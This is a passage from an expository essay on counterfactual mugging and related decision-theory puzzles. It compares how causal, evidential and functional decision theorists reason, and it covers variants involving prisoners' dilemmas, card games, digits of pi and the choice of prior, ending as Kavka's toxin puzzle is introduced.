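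She can look for matches with ordinary methods, such as comparing two pieces of code, or feeding two processes a wide range of inputs and looking for one that gives different outputs. If somebody claims to be a predictor, she can check their record and run randomised trials to see whether the predictions rest on a superficial correlation. A predictor that simulates her would pass, but one that reads a gene associated with two-boxing would not, because her decision can't change her genes. In that version of Newcomb's problem, she takes both boxes. The proposal's proponent acknowledges that it has limits. For example, an Omega that rewarded agents for following their second-best rule would defeat it.

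The proponent mentions the mugging without working through it, but the steps are easy to apply. Let *r* be the agent's probability that Omega's prediction matches her decision process. If it does, a rule of paying on tails is worth $4,950 on average. If it doesn't, Omega ignores her rule, and paying costs her $50 on average. So paying beats the default when *r* is greater than 0.01. This agrees with the threshold for an imperfect Omega, because an Omega that matches her 1% of the time and otherwise guesses at random is right 50.5% of the time.

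These figures again average over both sides of the coin. If the agent instead calculates the value of her default after seeing tails, as CDT does, refusing is worth $0 and every rule that includes paying is worth −$100, however certain she is that Omega simulates her. Randomised trials and comparisons of code can establish that paying on tails goes with a prize on heads, but not whether that prize should count for someone who has seen tails. The proponent counts it, arguing that players of games routinely accept a loss in one branch to follow a policy that does well in the others, but doubts that the meaning of "rational" can settle whether to judge the branch or the policy.

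## Whether the person who lost the toss has a reason to pay

The $4,950 is an average over both sides of the coin, but by the time Omega asks for money, the agent knows which side came up. Paying makes her $100 poorer, and nobody will receive the $10,000. She can accept Fiona's calculation and still object that it only shows how she would want to behave if she didn't know the result. She now has to decide whether to give away $100 for nothing. MacAskill defends a general form of this objection, the principle of guaranteed payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each act will bring her should choose the one that brings the most.

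Chris Leong, who started a long discussion of the puzzle on the LessWrong forum in 2019, was inclined to pay but thought that most of the usual reasons didn't meet the objection. A person who refuses accepts that refusing would have cost her $10,000 had the coin landed heads, but she denies that this matters now, so reminding her of it doesn't answer her. Yudkowsky had defended one-boxing with the slogan that rational agents should win, and one-boxers do end up with the million. The slogan doesn't help here, because after tails the person who refused has more money. Nesov himself ends *Counterfactual Mugging* by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

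### What she would have bound herself to do

Nesov's contract gives anyone who signs it a reason to pay, because it penalizes refusal. The agent would gladly have signed it before the toss, and many people take this as a reason to pay even without a contract, but she faces no penalty for refusing because she never signed.

In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box as though she had committed herself to it usually finds the million inside. Leong points out that in the mugging, by contrast, the agent gains by acting as though she had never committed herself to paying. She then finds that she hadn't, and she keeps her $100.

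One person who answered Leong put the argument better, as a demand for consistency between plans and acts. A person on her way to the grocery store may sensibly turn back when she learns that it is closed. But she should not plan to go *even if it is closed* and then turn back because it is. Carl does something like this. Before the toss, he instructs his later self to pay if the coin lands tails. He then learns that it landed tails, which the instruction already allowed for, and does not pay.

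This is an oddity in CDT, but the comparison leaves out why Carl gave the instruction. He can gain from a plan to pay, because Omega may reward it, whereas nobody gains from a plan to visit a closed shop. He never thought that paying on tails was worth doing for its own sake. Once the coin has landed tails, the plan can't bring him anything, so he can consistently want to have the plan and not want to carry it out.

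Wanting to bind one's later self doesn't always mean that the later self would be making a mistake, either. Suppose an egoist is about to split into two copies, one of whom will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the split, the egoist cares about both copies and hopes the chooser will give the other copy two units. The chooser is also an egoist, so it takes the one unit. Each judges its own interests correctly, but their interests differ. A refuser can similarly say that two possible futures mattered to her before the toss and only one matters now.

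Leong's respondent thinks that a rational agent's preferences should not shift like this. The refuser can reply that hers haven't shifted, because she always wanted money in the world she actually lives in and has now learned which world that is.

Leong and his respondent agree that anyone thinking about the mugging today should resolve to pay in future ones. They disagree about the person who learns of the game only after losing the toss. The respondent allows that a reasonable agent might refuse a few muggings before learning to pay, and thinks only refusing forever would be clearly wrong. Leong replies that Nesov's agent meets Omega once, so allowing a few refusals amounts to letting her refuse. The respondent answers that no real agent comes out of nowhere with a single problem to solve, since whatever evolved, taught or built her had already done some thinking ahead. That may explain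 why many agents would already be disposed to pay, but it doesn't give an agent without that disposition a reason to pay.

### Payers do better on average

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asks the reader to imagine Omega instead saying that it would have given her $10,000, but it predicted she would refuse to pay after losing the toss. Anyone told this would wish to be the sort of person who pays. And someone who wants to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens had better do X when Y happens.

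Another commenter objects that the coin has already landed and the agent has lost. The argument ranks dispositions, and a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it is sometimes a pure loss. Refusing shows that the agent lacked a disposition that would have been good to have before the toss, but she loses nothing by showing this. A third commenter wonders how much of the argument depends on human habits. If paying today made her more reliable tomorrow, she would have an ordinary causal reason to pay, which Carl could also accept. Nesov rules out the most obvious benefit of this kind by making the deal unique.

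The phrase "on average" also makes paying sound more profitable than it is for someone who has lost. If Omega tossed a new coin every week for a year, a payer could expect to end up 52 × $4,950 = $257,400 richer, and refusers would see payers making money. Abram Demski describes a less comfortable case in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024). A week after the first mugging, Omega returns with the same request and explains that it is still using the result of last week's toss. By the probabilities held before the toss, the offer is as good as it was the first time. If this went on for a year, Fiona would hand over $5,200, knowing each week that there was no prize, even though her expected gain before the toss would again have been $257,400. Her position is consistent, because if the first payment is justified then so is the fifty-second. But some of the appeal of paying seems to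 come from imagining a long run in which the prizes arrive, and Fiona would never receive one in this case.

If the agent hears about the coin in advance and can bet on it at even odds, a payer can turn her average gain into a certain one by staking $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she receives $10,000 from Omega and loses her stake. If it lands tails, she wins $5,050 and pays Omega $100. Either way she ends up $4,950 ahead, whereas no bet at even odds can put a refuser ahead on both outcomes. The disposition to pay therefore has a definite cash value before the toss, but Nesov's agent had no warning and could place no bet. Even with the bet, a payer who sees tails would have $100 more if she then refused.

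Leong thinks the appeal to averages is circular. The defender of paying wants to show that outcomes the agent knows didn't happen should count, and argues that people who count them do better on average, but that average includes those same outcomes. Leong's respondent says the case for refusing is circular too, because judging the choice by the money left after tails assumes that only tails counts. Both objections are correct, so each side's argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

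The respondent tries to break the tie by asking what decision theory is for. If people study it to guide their future choices, they should compare theories by the results they can expect from following each one from now on, before any future coin is tossed. This is a good reason to adopt a theory that recommends paying. The refuser can accept this and reply that she was asking a different question, whether a particular $100 is well spent.

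Someone who can't decide between these standards might hedge. Let *u* be her probability that the lost branch should count. If it should, paying is worth $4,950, and if it shouldn't, paying costs her $100. Paying is then better when *u* × $4,950 is greater than (1 − *u*) × $100, or when *u* is above about 0.02. Leong mentions the same one chance in fifty. He thinks hedging is sensible for someone who really meets Omega, but it doesn't show which standard is right. Hedging also puts the two standards on a common scale, although someone convinced she should refuse thinks the $4,950 measures nothing she has reason to want.

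Relatedly, she may care a little about the lost branch. If a dollar there matters to her *w* times as much as a dollar in her pocket, she pays Omega whenever *w* is above 0.01. If the prize were $101 instead of $10,000, she would pay only if *w* were above 0.99. FDT gives both sides of a fair coin equal weight and recommends paying in both versions. So feeling that one ought to pay in Nesov's version isn't strong evidence for FDT, because someone who gave the lost branch only a fiftieth as much weight as the actual one would feel the same.

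Some of the feeling may also come from ordinary fairness. A commenter on Nesov's post describes a $100 lottery with a $10,000 prize and only two tickets left. The seller calls while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys a ticket on your behalf with his own money. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, but it loses. Most people would think they owed Bob his $100. But Bob spent his own money and you may want him to do you similar favours again, whereas Omega has spent nothing and you will never meet it again.

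### What a designer would build

Another common argument considers what an engineer would want the agent to do, instead of what the agent's earlier self would want. Someone programming an artificial agent, which others might copy or inspect, would want it to pay when it loses a toss, because agents that do so would earn more on average. If a good designer would build an agent this way, perhaps a good agent would pay.

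The obvious reply is that the designer's choice depends on her not knowing how the coin landed, and the person facing Omega does know. Even if the coin landed yesterday, the designer has reason to build an agent that pays, as long as she hasn't learned the result and Omega's prediction will depend on what she builds. If she knows it landed tails, she will build one that refuses. Leong's respondent makes a similar point about updateless agents. An agent whose starting probabilities already included the result would refuse Omega, but only a maker who knew the result would want to build it that way.

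The respondent adds that highly capable agents would rewrite themselves to act as they would have committed to act, so anyone who wants to understand such agents should study agents that pay. This prediction is plausible for agents that have time to rewrite themselves before they meet Omega, but it doesn't establish what an agent that had no such opportunity should do.

### Whether she might be the simulation

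Unlike the others, the remaining argument for paying gives her a reason that Carl could accept. Omega has to work out what the agent would do if asked for $100. Suppose it does this by running a simulation of her that is detailed enough to have experiences, and the simulated person hears that the coin landed tails. The real agent and the simulated one then have the same evidence, so neither can tell which she is.

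If she is real, the coin landed tails and paying costs her $100. If she is simulated, the real coin landed heads, the simulated $100 is worthless, and her payment makes Omega give $10,000 to the real person. Let *s* be her probability of being the simulation, and suppose she cares about the real person's money as if it were her own. Paying is then worth *s* × $10,000 − (1 − *s*) × $100, which is positive whenever *s* is above about 0.01. If *s* is 0.5, paying is worth $4,950, the same as in Fiona's calculation.

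How she should arrive at *s* is less clear. In the forum exchange *Why is it a 50⁄50 chance?*, one participant suggests comparing the number of simulated people with the number of real ones. Another doubts that this will work, and describes a version in which Omega asks for $101, offers a prize of only $100, and runs two simulations. Paying in this version loses 50 cents on average, by the probabilities held before the toss. But if Omega runs the simulations only on heads and awards the prize only if both simulated people pay, counting people gives *s* = 2/3, and paying seems to be worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. She therefore pays, even though the policy loses money on average. Her calculation is wrong because it counts the same $100 twice, once for each simulated person. With Nesov's numbers, such errors don't change the decision, since almost any value of *s* favours paying, but this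 version shows that the simulation argument and FDT can disagree.

The argument also needs assumptions that Nesov doesn't make. He has Omega compute what the agent would do, and it might do this by studying her brain, without creating anyone who has experiences. Even if Omega does simulate a person, she might not care about the real one, especially if she expects to vanish once Omega has its answer.

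More importantly, in Nesov's story the agent knows that the coin landed tails. Someone who suspects that she is a simulation can't rule out heads, so her payment may have a real effect. Carl and Eve can therefore both pay after updating on everything they have observed. The argument gives a good reason to pay in a changed version of the problem, but it doesn't support FDT's refusal to update. It may even explain away some people's inclination to pay, if they are tacitly unsure how the coin landed.

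### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong and a forum member who writes as Cousin_it independently thought of a variant that removes the advantage of refusing. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks her for $100 *whichever way it landed*. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Her gains depend on what she would do on each side:

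| What she would do | Gain on heads | Gain on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here the two players are the same agent after seeing heads and after seeing tails. Whichever way the coin lands, refusing saves her $100 if she holds fixed what she would do had it landed the other way. An agent who reasons like this refuses in both cases and ends up with nothing.

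Fiona pays. When she sees tails, she sets the node for what her function returns on tails. Setting it to "pay" costs her $100 on tails and brings her $10,000 on heads, so it is worth $4,950 more on average than "refuse", whatever her function returns on heads. The same calculation applies if she sees heads, so she pays then too and nets $9,900 whichever way the coin lands.

People who refuse to pay in the original mugging can say that they miss out on money only in a world that doesn't exist. In the variant, they miss out on $9,900 in the actual world, however the coin landed. Leong concludes that it is wrong to consider only the branches consistent with what one knows.

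One critic of Leong's argument thinks that someone can pay in the variant for reasons that concern only the actual world. Omega has actually predicted what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way. She knows that the result of the toss makes no difference to how she reasons, so her choice now is very good evidence of what Omega predicted. If she pays, she should expect $10,000. The critic compares this to a prisoner's dilemma against a twin in which one room has green walls and the other blue. The colour gives neither twin a reason to choose differently. On this view, the agent pays for her own sake and needn't care about the person who saw the other side of the coin. She can still refuse in the original mugging, where she can gain nothing once the coin has landed tails, whatever Omega predicted.

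Leong at first wanted to treat the two choices as independent. He thought an agent comparing her options should set aside what she knows about how she decides, because otherwise she could rule out most of them in advance. He later conceded that the critic was right about the symmetrical version and suggested an asymmetrical one, in which Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. Someone who would pay $100 might not pay $200, so the two choices are less closely linked. They are probably still linked, though, since both sums are tiny compared with $10,000 and the same reasoning would normally settle both.

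Whether the two choices are linked matters a great deal to an agent who updates. Eve pays and gets her $9,900 if she thinks her choices on the two sides are linked, and refuses if she thinks they are independent. Fiona pays in either case, while Carl always refuses because Omega's prediction isn't an effect of what he does.

Leong suggests that the variant should lead people to evaluate whole policies instead of single choices, but doing so doesn't help an agent who updates first, either here or in the original mugging. After seeing tails, she considers only the right-hand column of the table, where "pay only on heads" has the highest value, so she refuses and hopes for $10,000. Had she seen heads, she would have considered the other column, picked "pay only on tails" and refused then too, so Omega gives her nothing.

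Leong later revised the case in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would have done had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything to her and asks for $1. After she decides, Omega opens the envelope, and if the prediction is that she would have refused, it does $1 million of damage to her. Leong is challenging the assumption that a rational agent stops caring about the worlds in which she observed something different. He quotes the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that every argument he knows for maximising expected utility relies on this assumption.

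A commenter on the revised case refuses to pay because "every route to me getting punished goes through my non-existent alter". As another commenter explains, this misunderstands the set-up. The person who saw the other side doesn't exist, but the envelope does, and it contains an accurate prediction about someone who has just announced that he would refuse. Carl can refuse without making this mistake. He accepts that the damage is probably coming, but keeps his $1 because the envelope is already sealed. He would reason the same way in Newcomb's problem, so a committed two-boxer has little new reason to change his mind.

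Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes all-upside cases, where ignoring the observation leaves the agent better off in her actual situation, from mixed-upside cases, where some of the benefit goes to versions of her in situations that did not occur. Demski thinks a natural theory that handles mixed-upside cases will probably handle all-upside ones too, but he finds it plausible that the two need different mechanisms, with firmer guarantees for all-upside cases and more compromise for mixed-upside ones. The variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, is all-upside, while Nesov's original mugging is mixed-upside. The variant therefore refutes a blanket ban on considering what one would have done in other circumstances, but someone can give up that ban and still refuse to pay $100 for a prize that nobody will receive.

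### Garrabrant's card game

Garrabrant invented a version of the mugging that doesn't need a superhuman being. Player A receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to player B. B then states a probability *p* that the card is high. A loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is. B loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high. B does best to be honest, because if he thinks the card is high with probability *q*, his expected loss is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. They play only once, and B can't see A's face, but he is very good at working out how she thinks.

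Suppose A's card is low. If she shows it, B states a probability of 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, B will infer from a hidden card that it is high, and his inference will cost her a dollar whenever she has a high one. The policies compare as follows:

- If she shows only low cards, she loses $0 on a low card and $1 on a high one, an average of $0.50.
- If she never shows her card, B always says 0.5 and she loses $0.25 each time.
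- If she shows only high cards, or shows every card, she again loses $0 on a low card and $1 on a high one.

Showing low cards some of the time doesn't help. If she shows them with probability *s*, her average loss is 1/(2(2 − *s*)) dollars, which rises steadily from $0.25 when *s* is 0 to $0.50 when *s* is 1. Her best policy is therefore never to show a card. Compared with always showing low cards, this saves her 75 cents when the card is high and costs her 25 cents when it is low, so hiding a low card is equivalent to paying Omega. Fiona hides it, but Carl and Eve, who have updated on the low card, show it.

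Garrabrant likes this version because the original can feel like a trick by Omega. Here A creates the difficulty herself by wanting to keep a secret. People similarly refuse to confirm or deny a rumour, even when the truth would not harm them, so that their silence on other occasions reveals nothing. The game also avoids the worry about No-mega, the imagined rival that rewards people for refusing Omega, because B has an ordinary reason to guess well and no interest in how A reasons.

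A has a reason to hide her low card only if B's estimate depends on her own decision function. If B simply assumed that nobody ever shows a card, he would say 0.5 after any hidden card, and A would save 25 cents by showing a low one. If he assumed that everybody shows low cards, hiding one would cost her a dollar. Most card players don't know their opponents well enough to make such an estimate. Friends and colleagues may, but they usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a reputation for discretion gives even Carl a reason to keep quiet.

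Hiding a low card in Garrabrant's game differs from bluffing in poker, which good players do without any unusual theory of rationality. Game theorists normally look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. A player who bluffs at an equilibrium does at least as well on average as she would by folding the same hand. Never showing a card isn't an equilibrium in Garrabrant's game, because if B expects A to hide every card, A gains 25 cents by showing a low one. Under standard game theory, she therefore shows it and loses 50 cents on average over all deals. She would do better if she could bind herself in advance to hide every card. Without such a commitment, a player looking at a low card can give the same answer as the person who refuses Omega. She doesn't have a high card, and hiding this one will cost her 25 cents.

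## Counterfactual mugging with a fact of arithmetic in place of the coin

Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th decimal digit of π instead of a coin, with "even" in place of tails and "odd" in place of heads. The sums of money and the condition for the prize stay the same. Omega tells the agent that the digit is even and asks her for $100. The digit is in fact 8, but few people know this, so before Omega spoke she would have given even and odd a probability of one half each. At those odds, paying was worth $4,950 on average, as it was with the coin.

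She now works out the digit and gets 8. The coin could have landed the other way, but no different history of the universe would have made this digit odd. If she still pays, she gives up $100 for the sake of a prize in a case that was logically impossible.

Omega must not have picked this digit because it is even, or the offer would be a safe way of taking people's money. It could remove the suspicion by asking her for a number before explaining the game and then using the digit at that position. But her choice of number would then play the role of the coin, because she could have named 10,001, where the digit is 5, and won the prize. To keep the case about arithmetic, somebody who hasn't worked out the digit has to write its position into the rules.

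### Uncertainty about what one could work out

By the standard rules of probability, anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of the digit. But real people and computers don't have time to do every calculation, so they can be unsure what follows from things they already accept. This doubt is called logical uncertainty. Someone who has it can still bet sensibly. If a winning $1 bet returned $3, she would gladly bet that the digit is even, or that it is odd.

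A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a forum post by Cousin_it, sees no reason in principle to treat logical uncertainty, such as not knowing the answer to a mathematical problem, differently from any other kind. He imagines someone with a safe that will open once she solves such a problem. Her uncertainty about the solution feels the same to her as her ordinary ignorance of what is in the safe, and both will end at the same moment.

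FDT's formula doesn't specify whether a calculation counts as an observation or as a change to the agent's probabilities. If Fiona treats Omega's announcement as her observation, her probabilities still give each parity one half, and she pays. If she works out the digit herself, those probabilities can naturally be said to have changed. She is practically certain that the digit is even, so setting her node to "pay" is worth −$100. She would therefore pay if she were told the digit but refuse if she calculated it, although she ends up with the same belief either way.

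### What Omega has to imagine

When a coin lands heads, Omega can still predict what the agent would have done on tails by working out what her decision function returns when the input is "tails". Another commenter on Cousin_it's post points out that this fails for a digit she can check. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what she would have done if it had been even and she had verified this, but she cannot correctly verify that an odd digit is even.

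Omega could imagine telling her that the digit is even while leaving her calculation alone, or it could also imagine her calculation coming out even. Her average gain, by the probabilities she held before calculating, depends on which it does:

| How she decides | Omega changes only what she is told | Omega changes her calculation too |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pays only if her calculation contradicts Omega | $5,000 | $0 |
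| Never pays | $0 | $0 |

In the middle row, if the digit is even, the agent's calculation agrees with what Omega tells her, and she keeps her $100. If the digit is odd, the imagined agent is told "even", calculates "odd", realises that she exists only in Omega's prediction, and pays. The real agent then collects $10,000. So if Omega changes only what the imagined agent is told, an agent who calculates the digit and acts on the result does slightly better than one who always pays. If Omega changes the calculation too, the imagined agent cannot tell that she is imagined, so she refuses to pay and the real agent does not get the $10,000.

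In *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), the forum member Diffractor develops this point for an agent that is a logical inductor, a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. An advanced logical inductor reaches the same digit through many different calculations, some of them hard to recognize. Omega would have to alter most of mathematics to make them all give the wrong digit. If it alters only the obvious ones, two agents who are equally sure of the digit can fare differently, because the changes can affect only one agent's calculations. Diffractor concludes that the problem is unfair. This fits the FDT paper's definition, under which a fair problem can't depend on how an agent reaches her decision.

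If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it is even, she pays" and "if it is even, she refuses", since anything follows from a falsehood. A possible repair, raised in discussion of Cousin_it's post, is for Omega to use whichever statement has the shorter proof. For a distant digit and a simple agent, the shorter proof will normally use facts about how she decides rather than the digits of π. One participant asks why she should lose the prize merely because some digit has a very short proof. The reply is that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent, because nobody would have committed in advance to pay on something she could already see was true.

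This restriction is sensible, but an agent may be unable to tell whether a problem meets it. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* notes that an agent too weak to calculate the digit also cannot prove that no short calculation exists. Demski replies that the agent could still guess from experience that the calculation is hard.

Because of these difficulties, "what she would have done if the digit were even" needs a definition that the corresponding phrase about a coin doesn't, though one may still work. Suppose Omega follows a clear rule and, when the digit is odd, gives her the prize if and only if she would have paid after convincing herself that it was even. Even then, it isn't settled whether she should pay.

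### Which earlier beliefs should count

Cousin_it's own argument for paying starts from a problem of Wei Dai's. An AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a program that will be able to, and the program will face Omega. The AI receives whatever the program wins. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on digits at all will accept. If it thinks it should act as it would want such a program to act, it should also pay when it can calculate the digit itself, even if the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

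Cousin_it found this conclusion startling. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), he returns to the problem and contrasts a "stupid" agent, which can't work out the result and should pay, with a "smart" one. But a stupid agent may program a smart one, or become smart itself by calculating for an hour.

Telling an agent to judge her choice *ex ante* is enough when the problem uses a coin. Her beliefs a minute before the toss, her beliefs a year earlier, and Omega's beliefs all gave heads a probability of one half, so it doesn't matter which she uses. The instruction is not enough when a fact of arithmetic replaces the coin, because people and machines learn such facts at different times and have never doubted some of them.

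For the 10,000th digit, which she has only just calculated, the obvious earlier standpoint is her own an hour ago, when she understood the offer but didn't know the answer.

Suppose Omega instead uses the second decimal digit of π, which is 4. The agent has known this digit since childhood, and before she learned it she probably had no views about π or about bets on its digits. To find a standpoint from which paying is worth $4,950, she has to imagine understanding the offer as an adult does without knowing that digit, and nobody has ever held that combination of beliefs.

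Even this is difficult if Omega asks for $100 because 2 + 2 is even, since someone who seriously doubted the parity of 2 + 2 would have no reason to trust the calculation that gave $4,950. In a comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski describes the general problem. He wants an agent to ignore enough mathematics to pay Omega, but not so much that she no longer understands the problem and acts arbitrarily, and he sees no clear line between ignoring enough and ignoring too much.

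His example is a large number that may or may not be prime. Suppose Omega picks a random number of about 100 digits, asks for $100 if it is composite, and on a prime gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on a composite. If *p* is the probability that the number is prime, paying is worth *p* × $10,000 − (1 − *p*) × $100, which is positive when *p* is above about 1 in 101. Around one number in 230 of this size is prime. The value of paying depends on how much simple checking comes before the standpoint she uses:

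- Knowing only the size of the number, she gives *p* = 1/230, and paying is worth about −$56.
- Knowing also that the number is odd, she gives *p* = 1/115, and paying is worth about −$12.
- Knowing also that 3 doesn't divide it, she gives *p* = 1/77, and paying is worth about $32.

Once she learns that the number is composite, paying is worth −$100. Each standpoint is reasonable, and she may have held all of them within a few seconds.

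Suppose two agents meet this Omega and both find that the number is composite. One started out knowing that it was odd, and the other also knew that 3 didn't divide it. They now have the same knowledge and the same goals, yet under the theory one should refuse and the other should pay. Differences in starting beliefs tend to shrink as people gather the same evidence, but this one can't, because both agents judge the lost branch by probabilities they never revise. A coin could produce the same disagreement if one agent had once thought it heavily weighted towards tails, but coin puzzles normally stipulate that the coin is fair.

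### Three candidate standpoints

An agent might use the beliefs she held when her decision function was fixed. For a program, that is when somebody finished writing it. The main reason for this choice, given by Demski, is that an agent who always follows the policy that looked best by her original beliefs never has a reason, by those beliefs, to rewrite herself. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a more everyday motive, something like cooperation with one's past self.

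People, however, have many past selves and, unlike programs, no date on which they were finished. The argument about rewriting has a gap even for programs. A commenter on Demski's essay on open-minded updatelessness observes that someone who programs a machine makes a different decision from the one the machine makes a thousand years later. The programmer's decision may be correlated with those of other people, and the machine's with those of other machines. It could therefore be wise to write a program that pays even though it would be unwise for the program to pay, or the reverse. Demski accepts that ruling this out requires an assumption. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched conditions under which agents keep their way of deciding over time, including agents that follow several versions of UDT. Such results support the view that using one's original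 beliefs is consistent, but a consistent agent can still be badly informed.

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* instead focuses on the predictor. He imagines Omega offering an agent $100 if the second prime number were 4 (it is 3), provided that she would pay $1 otherwise. It seems to him that she should ask how Omega came to choose this statement, not how likely she once thought it was to be true. If Omega picks true and false statements equally often, paying $1 when the statement is false may be part of a policy that does well overall.

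This handles 2 + 2 better than an appeal to the agent's own ignorance, since she can be unsure what Omega would ask about without being unsure of any arithmetic. But to treat Omega's choice as open, she has to set aside her knowledge that it led to this question, and the commenter doesn't know how far back she should go. Demski objects that if she adopts Omega's beliefs, she will accept bad deals. She would pay $10 for the sake of $1,000,000 in a world she had always given less than one chance in 100,000 of being real, merely because Omega had thought it likely. The commenter later concedes that she shouldn't pay an Omega that searches for complicated false statements, even if she can't tell that they are false.

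The remaining candidate is to update on logical facts but not on empirical ones, so that Fiona pays after tails and refuses after an even digit. A commenter on Cousin_it's post tentatively concludes that the agent shouldn't pay in the arithmetic case, because calculations differ from observations in UDT. An agent learns from an observation where she is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, and she can choose a policy for the whole collection. A calculation may show that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the collection she is choosing a policy for.

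However, she would still have wanted to bind herself before calculating, because a contract to pay was then worth $4,950 to her and she foresaw that she would refuse without one. FDT's defenders criticize the same reversal in Carl and Eve. The boundary between logical and empirical facts also depends on how she describes the problem. Nesov's coin is deterministic, so someone who knew exactly how Omega threw it could calculate the result. If Fiona treats the details of the throw as an observation, she ignores them and pays. If she treats them as background, like Omega's rules, they logically imply tails, and she refuses.

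Diffractor has a more careful version, in which the agent updates on every fact, logical or not, that would stay the same in the predictor's imagined scenario, and then chooses a policy for the rest. Suppose a first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega asks the agent for $1 if the second bit is 0, and pays her $2 if it is 1 and she would have paid had it been 0. If the agent ignores the first bit and always pays when asked, she makes 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents on average. If she looks at the first bit, she can adopt the policy of paying only when that bit is 1. This policy is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 when the first bit is 1 and nothing when it is 0, an average of 62.5 cents.

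She gains by looking only if Omega keeps the first bit unchanged when it imagines a different second bit. If it changes the first bit to match, the agent it imagines will see a 0 and refuse, so she should ignore the first bit. Diffractor takes this to mean that such problems are about influencing the calculation a predictor runs, and have little to do with caring about impossible worlds. His rule explains why she can safely update on the value of 2 + 2, which any sensible Omega would keep unchanged. For the 10,000th digit, she needs to know more about Omega than the story includes.

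### Acting on a poorly informed prior

An agent's prior is the set of beliefs she holds before she updates on evidence. Updating can let her recover from a bad prior, but she may not recover if she always acts on the original one. Suppose that Fiona once misremembered the 10,000th digit and gave "odd" a probability of 0.999. By those beliefs, she should be willing to pay up to $9.99 million when she finds that the digit is even, because 0.001 × $9,990,000 = 0.999 × $10,000. She now knows that she misremembered, but the theory as stated doesn't let her use that knowledge here.

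She can still calculate the digit and give the right answer in a quiz, since her earlier self would have wanted her to. Her old mistakes can hurt her only in deals that pay off in branches she has ruled out. Demski argues that such deals may be hard to avoid. He imagines an agent whose prior is split evenly between being on Earth and being in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on Earth. If she is on Earth and meets Nesov's Omega, paying is worth $4,950. She will refuse if the lizards offer more than that, even though she can see that she is on Earth. Even if Lizard World has only a 1% chance, a reward above 99 × $4,950 = $490,050 makes her refuse.

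One commenter replies that an agent who updates has similar problems, since she might give up apples for life because she suspects that a god will reward her for it after death. Demski thinks the problem is worse for UDT, because an agent who updates rules out Lizard World when she sees that she is on Earth, whereas one who follows UDT keeps giving it its original weight. Another commenter expects imaginary beings who punish what the lizards reward to cancel them out, as No-mega's opposite was supposed to cancel out No-mega. Demski withdraws his claim that UDT with a broad prior will probably fail to learn, but he doubts that everything cancels. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world she knows little about, and he expects that such a prior will often give imaginary worlds more influence over her than the one she is in, unless somebody designs it with this problem in mind.

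Demski suggests that people don't yet know which prior they endorse and should keep revising it as they find out. He proposes, among other conditions, that an agent judge each choice by beliefs that lag behind her current ones but eventually take account of everything she has learnt. If those beliefs lagged by a month, she would pay an Omega that had just revealed a digit, but if it returned every week about the same digit, she would stop paying after about four visits. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on these questions, objects that she can't know in advance which revisions are safe. For example, somebody might reward people for never revising their priors, and she would lose that reward by revising hers. Demski is willing to assume, for the sake of a tidy theory, that such offers don't arise. Without that assumption, he would have her accept some of them and decline others.

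He also tries treating her choice as a bargain between the branches. Suppose Omega will visit her five times about the same coin and she starts with $500. If she pays *k* times, she ends with $500 − $100*k* in the losing branch and $500 + $10,000*k* in the winning one. Under FDT, she averages the two amounts and pays all five times. A standard solution from bargaining theory instead maximises their product, which is largest when she pays twice, leaving her with $300 in the losing branch and $20,500 in the winning one. This solution assumes that both sides can gain from a deal, but the person who has lost the toss gains nothing by paying. Demski acknowledges this and asks the reader to imagine the payments as part of a larger agreement from which she also benefits.

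## The toxin puzzle and whether one can intend to drink

Someone who pays Omega after tails gives up $100 for a prize that nobody receives, whereas someone who drinks Kavka's toxin already has a million dollars, for which she would happily have accepted a day of pain. But she would keep the million even if she poured the toxin away. Because she can see this in advance, she may be unable to form the intention to drink that would earn her the money.

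### The offer and its conditions

The billionaire in Kavka's story pays a person to intend, at midnight, to drink the toxin the following afternoon. The person only has to sign an agreement beforehand. She has no doubt that the brain scanner will read her intention correctly. Her spouse, a biochemist, confirms that the toxin has no lasting effects, and her daughter, a lawyer, confirms that the money would arrive hours before she is due to drink the toxin.

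At first she is delighted, because she expects to collect the money and skip the drink. Then she realises that someone planning this at midnight doesn't intend to drink. She considers intending to drink tonight and changing her mind tomorrow, but this fails for the same reason, since at most she would be intending to intend.

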